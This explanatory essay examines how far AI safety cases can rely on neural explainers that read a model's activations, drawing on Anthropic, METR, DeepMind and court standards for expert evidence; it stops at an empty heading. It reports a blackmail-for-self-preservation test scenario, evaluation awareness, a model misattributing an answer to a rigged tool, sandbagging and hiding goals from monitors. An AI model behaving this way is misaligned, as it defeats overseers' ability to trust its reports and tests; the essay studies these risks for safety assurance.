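# Evidence standards for neural explainers in AI safety cases

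## What are neural explainers and safety cases?

A neural explainer is a trained model that reads the internal numbers of another AI model and describes them in ordinary language. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of large language models already use explainers in pre-release audits. Anyone who uses an explainer's description to judge whether a model is safe has to decide how much to trust it.

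*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports one such description from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026. In a simulated setting, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to retire it and was having an affair. The test was whether it would blackmail Kyle to stay in service. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a safety test. The researchers also applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of the two main kinds of explainer, to the model's internal numbers. The resulting text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

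If that description is true, the good result is somewhat weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not. If the description is false, auditors who relied on it would wrongly discount a sound result. The model's own text cannot show whether the description is true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the model's true belief is unobservable. Relying on the description therefore requires some other justification. The same problem arises with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is under test, and adds that the model does not always state this recognition.

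### Activations and the models that read them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation encodes some of what the model has computed about the text so far and some of what it will use to choose the next words. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the activation at the line break apparently encoded the rhyme "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. Nobody could see this by looking at the numbers, and an explainer is meant to make it readable. The model whose activations the explainer reads is called the target model.

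An activation oracle is an explainer that answers a question about given activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe the procedure. The oracle typically starts as a copy of the target model. Researchers run the target on some text and copy out one or more activations from a chosen layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder they add the copied activation to the oracle's own:

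h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the activation copied from the target, and the bars denote vector length. The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so its strength does not depend on where it came from. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt and answers in words.

The oracle learns to do this from questions with known answers. Some concern hidden instructions. For example, the target is told to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must describe the assistant's tone from activations alone. Another model, which can see the instructions, writes the correct answers. Other training questions are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which can be done with any text. The full training set has about a million examples.

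Researchers hope that practice on easy questions carries over to hard ones. In one trial, Karvonen and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to give hints for a secret word without ever saying it. They asked the oracle what the word was. In their illustration it correctly answers "tree", although its training had included no activations from a model altered in this way. The oracle also often guesses wrong, and because it was not trained to express uncertainty, its guesses sound as confident as its genuine readings. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists hallucination, vagueness and a lack of verifiable faithfulness among the faults of current oracles.

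This kind of training is limited because researchers can write an answer key only for things they can find out by other means, which seldom include what a model represents but does not say. NLAs need no answer key. An NLA consists of two more models, both initialized from the target model. The verbalizer takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. The reconstruction score measures how closely its output matches the original.

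Training runs in two stages. In the first, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise snippets of text by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Without this stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even while their reconstruction improved. The second stage doesn't use the summaries. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation, and the reconstructor trains alongside it. Neither stage checks whether the description is true of the activation, which is why Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can be good enough to identify an activation while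 describing it wrongly.

In use, the main difference is that nobody puts a question to an NLA. This has an advantage: an oracle that faces the question whether a user is Russian can take the hint and guess, whereas the verbalizer has no such hint to follow. The price is that the property an auditor cares about may never come up. NLAs are also slow, with hundreds of tokens of output for every activation, so auditors sample. For the blackmail test, Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it examined 50 randomly chosen tokens from each of the model's responses. (The card calls the tool an "activation oracle", but describes one that wrote free-form text and answered no set questions. It appears to be the tool that Anthropic published three months later as the NLA, since both documents describe the same cases.)

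Probes and sparse autoencoders are older tools that also work on activations, but they don't produce sentences. A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, so each new property needs a new probe. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features from a fixed, learned dictionary, and people or other models must then interpret each feature.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the safety case to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Those industries had tried to assure safety by following specific design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether this made anyone examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. The safety case must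 also state the conditions under which it holds. Critics say that a good safety case is very hard to write or to review, and that a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this notation to AI. A claim is a statement about the system, and evidence is the data that supports it. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of the three.

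Suppose a developer wants to release a model as an office assistant with access to company email. The claim is that the model will not blackmail staff. The evidence is 200 simulated runs in which it never did. The argument is that the simulation is similar enough to real use for the behaviour to carry over. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. A blackmail attempt in a pilot deployment would rebut the claim. Finding that the scoring software had missed veiled threats would undermine the evidence. If the model had recognised that it was in a simulation, the record of the 200 runs would still be accurate, but the argument that the behaviour carries over to real use would fail. This last type is called an undercutting defeater, and the NLA's sentence about a constructed scenario is an example.

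The developer might answer that defeater by running an explainer, such as an NLA, on all 200 simulations. If no description mentions a test, the developer could add this to the case as evidence that the model took the scenario for real. The explainer then becomes part of the safety argument and brings new defeaters. It may miss suspicion that is present, or it may have been trained on a different version of the model. Anthropic trained its explainer on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and kept applying it to later ones, where it found the explanations still relevant and useful. That is reasonable in an investigation, but a safety case would have to argue that the explainer still works on the later versions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that developers maintain a safety case from the start of development through decommissioning, so they would need to revisit this argument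 with every update.

### Three kinds of statement

What it takes to check an explainer depends on what its description is about.

Some statements are about the text that the target model read. For the carrot couplet, the NLA's output referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anyone with the transcript can catch this kind of confabulation (a fluent but false statement). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA made false statements about the text at a substantial rate, though most stayed close to its theme. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention.

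Other statements are about what caused the model's behaviour, and testing them requires an experiment, usually changing the input and running the model again. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message from someone who was awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggested that something other than this obvious suspect had triggered the reply. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and ran the prompt again, the model still answered in Russian. This showed only that the word was not necessary, not what the trigger was. Stronger confirmation came from the training data, where the researchers later found foreign-language conversations in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

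Statements about what the model believes or intends can't be checked against a transcript or settled by a single rerun. Researchers can make a test more realistic and see whether the explainer reports less suspicion from the model, but that is indirect evidence. Anthropic raises a further difficulty in its own summary of the activation oracle research. A target model may have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle with practice in guessing demographics could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's.

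A single description often mixes these kinds, as the sentence from the blackmail test does. It is correct about the text, since the scenario was constructed. But that is little evidence that the model regarded the scenario as constructed, because an explainer that picked up the contrived plot from the activation could have written the same words. Whether suspicion caused the model to refrain from blackmail is a separate question. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with being tested, blackmail stayed near zero. This counts against suspicion as the cause, although by the explainer's own measure a good deal of suspicion remained.

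The same care applies to a case in which auditors rigged a software tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had produced it, and the explainer's output at that point included the phrase "a deceptive response". The researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then relied on that earlier result. This explains why the model reported 491, but not whether "deceptive" describes an intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the word more mildly, as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, because the references to deception appeared only once the model was giving its answer.

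An explainer used to flag problems has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of real problems that it fails to report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases in which it reports a problem. If a model suspected it was being tested in 100 runs and the explainer flagged 80 of them, the miss rate is 20 per cent. If the explainer also flagged 5 of 100 runs in which the model had no such suspicion, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Both rates can be calculated only from cases in which someone already knows the truth. The transcript provides it for statements about the text, and an experiment often can for statements about causes. Beliefs and intentions have no such record, and a confabulation rate measured on statements about the text cannot be assumed to apply to them. The nearest substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a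 hidden trait so that they know in advance what the explainer should find.

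## How do explainer reports enter safety arguments today?

The acceptable miss and false-alarm rates for an explainer depend on how auditors use its reports. They can use a report to suggest what to investigate, to show that a fault exists, or to show that none does. The last use is the most demanding, and most safety cases need it because they have to establish an absence, for example that a model will not blackmail staff.

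### Leads, problems and absences

When researchers investigated the Russian reply from Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's explanations served as a lead. They pointed away from the obvious trigger, and the researchers eventually found faulty conversations in the training data. Those conversations are evidence whether or not anyone trusts the NLA. An explainer that only supplies leads can be wrong quite often and still be useful, provided that auditors have time to check them. A false lead takes an afternoon to check, and if the explainer misses a problem, the auditors are no worse off than they would have been without it.

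A finding of a problem has no such backing. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model deceived its user, based only on the word "deceptive" in the explainer's output. The conclusion then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on what the word means, which was unclear in the case of the rigged software tool.

In a safety case, a finding of a problem acts as a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, a report can justify delaying the case without proving the fault. If an explainer with a modest false-alarm rate suggests that a model recognised a test, reviewers can reasonably ask the developer to address that doubt, but not conclude that the model is deceptive.

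A finding that a fault is absent relies on the explainer not having reported it. This is weak evidence unless the explainer would probably have reported the fault had it been there, so someone must first measure how often it misses faults of the same kind. Anthropic also examined only a sample of tokens in the blackmail test, and even a perfect explainer would reveal nothing about what the model represented only at other tokens. An activation oracle answers only the questions that auditors thought to ask. Follow-up work can make up for such weaknesses when the explainer produces a lead, but auditors have nothing to follow up when it reports no fault.

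### What safety-case proposals say about interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and explainers are one of its tools. In its 2024 plans for safety case research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, described two roles for interpretability. An interpretability method can serve as a detector of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, or as a mitigation that helps remove it. A safety case that uses a detector also needs evidence that the detector is accurate, which might come from a red team (a group that tries to make a safety measure fail). AISI offered this as an intuition and did not work out the details.

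In the audits Anthropic has described, explainers work as detectors. A developer could try to turn one into a mitigation by retraining a model until the explainer stopped reporting that the model suspected it was being tested. But the retraining might leave the suspicion in place and only change the activations so that the explainer missed it. The developer would need a different detector to find out.

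AISI also says that trusting any negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safeguard, "requires positive arguments that the search process is reliable". For a red team, that means showing that its members had the skill and the incentive to succeed. The equivalent for an explainer would be measuring how often it misses the relevant kind of fault and giving a reason to expect the same rate on the model under review.

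In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety-case components for more capable models. One sketch rests on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs. All three were arguments the company might use one day. A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had never prepared a complete case of this kind and knew of none from any other frontier developer.

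Safety engineers had considered interpretability before large language models became the main concern. Ward and Habli's 2020 assurance pattern, a reusable argument structure for machine learning in safety-critical systems, covers whether the developer has chosen the right interpretability method and format for the audience, time and setting. By that standard, an explainer must be assessed for each use. An NLA may suit an engineer looking for leads but not a reviewer deciding on a release.

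A more recent scheme treats information about a model's internals as an ordinary kind of evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, including "mechanistic" evidence alongside empirical tests, formal methods and field data. They also write that the inner workings of large neural networks resist any causal or mechanistic interpretation. The scheme therefore includes mechanistic evidence, but little such evidence could be as complete as engineers expect an analysis of a mechanical part to be.

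Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, comes closest to specifying a role for explainers. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests suggest no propensity to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. The last claim amounts to saying that the detector's miss rate is low. Apollo Research ties this claim to written reasoning that people can read. An explainer might extend it to reasoning that the model does not write down, but only if someone has shown that the explainer would detect such reasoning.

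### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a method for building and reviewing safety cases for critical systems in general. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) applies the method to Google DeepMind's argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers worked on the case for about one day a week over three months, with limited help from Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research.

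The argument has two premises. One is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm (H) only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans (S) and basic situational awareness (A), an understanding of its own circumstances. The other is that the model lacks at least one of these:

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers looked for defeaters to each. They cited accidents against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. In both cases, access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause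 severe harm without anyone hiding anything.

The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth or situational awareness rested on tests, and here the reviewers had to judge how much the results were worth. Assurance 2.0 draws on confirmation theory for this. A piece of evidence E supports a claim C if E would be more expected were C true than were it false, and one measure of the support is the likelihood ratio:

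P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The imaginary explainer from the previous section flagged 80 per cent of the runs in which the model suspected a test and 5 per cent of the runs in which it did not. A flag is therefore 16 times as likely when the model suspects a test as when it does not (80 / 5). A missing flag is only 4.75 times as likely when the model does not suspect a test as when it does (95 / 20). The explainer's reports are thus much weaker evidence that suspicion is absent than that it is present.

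Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish ratios of this kind. They considered the probabilities too subjective and the items of evidence too dependent on one another, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured. Dependence would also be a problem for explainers. If an explainer cannot detect a certain form of suspicion, 200 runs in which it reports none are not 200 separate pieces of evidence.

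The reviewers graded the evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They asked whether the tests were good stand-ins for the capability, how clearly the model had performed poorly on them, and how far the results would carry over to deployment. The stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did not show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The two reviewers who did the grading said it forced them to examine the evidence properly, although the grades were not directly useful.

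An explainer with a good benchmark score would probably receive similar grades. If it recovers a word that researchers trained a model to hide, that is fair evidence that it can recover such words, but weak evidence that it would detect a hidden goal that arose by accident in a much larger model.

Under Assurance 2.0, a developer may leave a defeater unresolved only as a residual doubt, after assessing, communicating and accepting the risk. Google DeepMind named several defeaters itself and still expected its case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that it neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. On this view, a developer that discloses that its explainer sometimes confabulates would also have to estimate how often this happens and show that the conclusion still holds.

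The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In one that bears directly on explainers, they note that the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model had no dangerous capabilities, and that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They conclude that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with such high stakes. This is a good reason to want evidence from inside the model, but it does not show that any particular method of obtaining that evidence is reliable.

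In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is a self-contained description of an assurance method, together with the argument for why the method works and the conditions it needs. A reviewer can check whether the developer met those conditions. A theory for explainers would have to cover, among other things, which models and layers the explainer can read, what kinds of statement it gets right and how often, and what changes to the target model would make those accuracy figures obsolete.

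### The safety engineers' criticism

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more generally that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the practice. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made after development, that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, engineers make an aircraft safe by making decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one of many steps.

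They also criticize how some arguments are built. One published template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided.

This criticism also applies to an explainer's findings of absence, as when a developer runs an NLA shortly before release, sees no mention of hostile plans and cites that result as evidence for the claim "the model has no hostile plans". Feakins, Habli and Morgan would ask what hazards the developer had identified, what it had done in training to reduce them, and who had accepted the remaining risk. They accept that a qualitative understanding of a model's internals could inform a safety case. Explainers fit their approach best when used to find leads. A lead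 such as the one about Russian can expose a fault in the training data, which the developer can then repair.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that engineering practice would solve the problem. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, to which Feakins and Habli also belong. Engineers start by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually focus on harm from intended use rather than from an adversary. Long argues that anyone who tries to apply these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific questions.

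The disagreement is about whether AI developers neglect methods that would work or whether those methods require knowledge that nobody has yet. If Long is right, explainers matter more, because they might supply some of the missing knowledge. But they would also be harder to validate, because engineers could not simply adopt a test procedure from another industry.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

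As far as the published reviews show, none of the safety arguments for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 depends on an explainer's report. The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on behavioural tests. Explainers' use is documented only in the work on Opus 4.6, where they provided leads and supporting evidence.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, as practice for a future obligation under its own safety policy. Sabotage here means autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They deliberately avoided calling the report a "safety case" because that name might imply that the company had met a risk level fixed in advance, and they wanted to describe the risk as they saw it.

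Anthropic also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review the argument and some unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the main kinds of public evidence: capability tests, tests for specific threats, a pilot alignment audit, trials with model organisms, the behaviour of deployed models, similarity to earlier models, and safeguards. It does not list interpretability separately.

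METR agreed that the risk was low, but several of its criticisms are relevant to what an explainer would need to add. It thought that a model could hide misaligned goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, particularly if training had put pressure on that reasoning. Anthropic first described this pressure as negligible, but after METR asked it to check again, it found that the pressure may not have been. A tool that reads unwritten reasoning would help detect goals that the model doesn't write down.

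METR found the model-organism trials less convincing than Anthropic did. Auditors found the planted behaviours, but these were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the result revealed little about subtler or rarer misalignment. An explainer that passed the same trials would face the same objection.

METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. This is a practical test of whether a safety case depends on an explainer. If a developer cannot say whether its conclusion would hold without the explainer's reports, reviewers cannot tell how rigorously to examine those reports.

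Interpretability is more prominent in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists four general claims on which Anthropic relied. One is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. That assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Another is that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from such an assessment.

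To conclude that something is absent, Anthropic needs to show both that its search found nothing and that the search would have found something if it were there. METR agreed with the first claim. On whether the model could have hidden its goals, METR recorded its position as "Uncertain" and judged that the evidence, taken together, was not convincing. In AISI's terms, Anthropic had negative evidence but lacked a strong positive argument that the search was reliable.

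METR's main concern was evaluation awareness. It expected models to recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, which made good behaviour in them less informative. It also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and its effects more deeply. The NLA's sentence about a "constructed scenario" is evidence about evaluation awareness, but Anthropic addressed the doubt with an experiment on the model's behaviour rather than relying on the explainer alone.

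METR did not assess any explainer by name or weigh the interpretability investigations separately from the other three inputs, so its review provides no outside judgment of how far to trust explainers. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, so its assurance came partly from experience after release and not only from the search before it.

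Two of METR's smaller points would also apply to explainers. Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim about goals. Without such a standard for explainers, auditors could explain away an output such as "a deceptive response" after seeing it. METR also advised Anthropic to keep some assessment techniques out of any iteration or optimisation. An explainer held back this way would be more informative than one whose reports had already guided changes to the model.

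### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

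The proposal is more specific about procedure. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The executives in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

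OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed environments) during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. The company's summary also lists blocking safeguards but doesn't mention interpretability. An explainer could be part of the monitoring or the alignment tests, and a safety case that relied on it would have to show how good its reports are as evidence.

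Some researchers doubt that reviewers of safety cases would have reliable evidence to judge them by. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

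Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under strong pressure to continue, Westover argues, reviewers would fall back on unprincipled judgement, and companies would carry on with the reviewers' approval. If that is right, explainers could make matters worse as well as better, because reviewers with no agreed standard for such evidence would find it hard to reject a fluent, persuasive account that describes a model's thoughts as harmless.

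## What do courts ask of a technical method before hearing it?

For a century, courts have faced a version of this problem, in which a specialist presents the output of a method that the people deciding the case cannot check for themselves. Under American law, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the evidence (its admissibility), and the jurors then decide how far to believe it (its weight).

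### From Frye to Rule 702

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from a case about lie detection. In the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man convicted of second-degree murder appealed because the trial judge had barred an expert from testifying about a "deception test". The expert had recorded the man's systolic blood pressure, on the theory that the conscious effort of lying raises it. The appeals court sided with the trial judge, holding that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one. According to Jill Lepore's history of the case, *On Evidence* (2015), the opinion set the rule for seven decades, and several states still follow it.

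The blood-pressure test, like an explainer, turned an internal signal into a statement about what its subject was hiding. Under the general-acceptance rule, judges did not have to assess the science behind such a test. But admission depended on whose acceptance counted, and a method could be admitted without anyone knowing how often it was right.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) replaced this rule in the federal courts. Two families had claimed that a morning sickness drug caused their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had excluded their experts for relying on analyses that the field did not accept. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge must instead make sure that expert testimony rests on a reliable foundation and is "relevant to the task at hand". It suggested five considerations, none of them decisive on its own: whether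 the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court illustrated the relevance requirement with the phases of the moon. Knowledge of the phases can establish whether a particular night was dark, but not, without further evidence, whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, showing that an NLA reliably identifies the topic of a passage from an activation does not establish that it is valid for detecting intentions.

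In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty from scientists to technical experts of every kind. After a tyre blew out and a passenger died, an engineer examined the tyre by sight and touch for four signs of misuse such as underinflation. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. The tyre was old, worn and badly repaired, and it showed some of the signs faintly, but he judged them too slight to count. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It considered whether his way of reading faint signs could support a conclusion about this tyre, not whether inspecting tyres by eye is reasonable in general. An auditor makes a similar judgement when deciding whether "a deceptive response" in an explainer's output amounts to a finding of deception.

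Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence contains the main requirements. Expert testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating them as questions of weight. Judges could therefore leave the jury to resolve doubts about whether a method worked at all.

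### Machine output with no expert behind it

Rule 702 covers AI output when a testifying expert relies on it. It does not clearly cover output presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button", as in Furman's example of facial recognition. According to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. In a safety case, the equivalent would be an employee who copies an NLA's sentences into a release report without knowing how often such sentences are true.

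The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would require anyone offering "machine-generated evidence" without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements, if that rule would apply to the same statement from a human witness. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

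Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. Commenters also disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. Some saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant. A witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate terms made for human experts to fit models and algorithms.

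Critics also worried that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and others feared that it would invite parties to do without human experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

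The committee's May 2026 redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

The accompanying note lists matters for the judge to consider, and most also apply to explainers. They include whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually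 find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the output may overcome that finding by having an expert describe the training and by producing validation studies with a low error rate.

That exception matters for explainers because nobody can yet fully trace how a verbalizer gets from an activation to a particular sentence, although its makers can describe its training in detail. Under the draft note, the case for admitting such a sentence would therefore rest mainly on measured performance.

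Rule 707 was not in force at the end of 2026. In May, the committee decided not to send the redraft out for comment and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. An October symposium was to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as slowly moving toward shelving the wider AI project.

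Bellin would drop the expert-witness approach and extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, with many exceptions. Furman's committee thinks the existing rule is probably a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Auditors can partly cross-examine an activation oracle by asking it follow-up questions, but consistent answers may only show that it makes the same mistake each time.

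### Foundational validity and validity as applied

Judges applying these rules still need to know what counts as evidence of reliability. The most influential attempt to explain this is a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. It covers forensic methods in which an examiner compares two samples, such as two fingerprints, and decides whether they come from the same source.

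PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured rates that are good enough for the intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same answer again, and reproducible means that different examiners agree. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a particular case be capable of using the method reliably, have done so, and claim no more certainty than the studies support. PCAST tied foundational validity to Rule 702's requirement of reliable methods, and validity as applied to its requirement of reliable application.

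Many of these methods depend on judgements that examiners make in their heads. PCAST concluded that the way to validate such a method is to treat the examiner as a black box. Researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. In PCAST's view, long experience and good professional practice cannot substitute for such studies. The Department of Justice has disputed this, arguing that laboratories can also establish validity in other ways.

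The black-box approach suits explainers because it does not require anyone to understand how they produce their output. Model organisms can serve as samples from a known source. Foundational validity would then mean that a given type of explainer makes a given kind of statement correctly, at a measured rate, across models like the one under review. Validity as applied would depend on whether the auditors read the right layer, used an explainer that still matched the current version of the target, and reported its output without embellishment. Anthropic used an explainer trained on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 to read later snapshots, which raises a question about validity as applied that a good benchmark score would not settle.

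### The Daubert factors for an explainer

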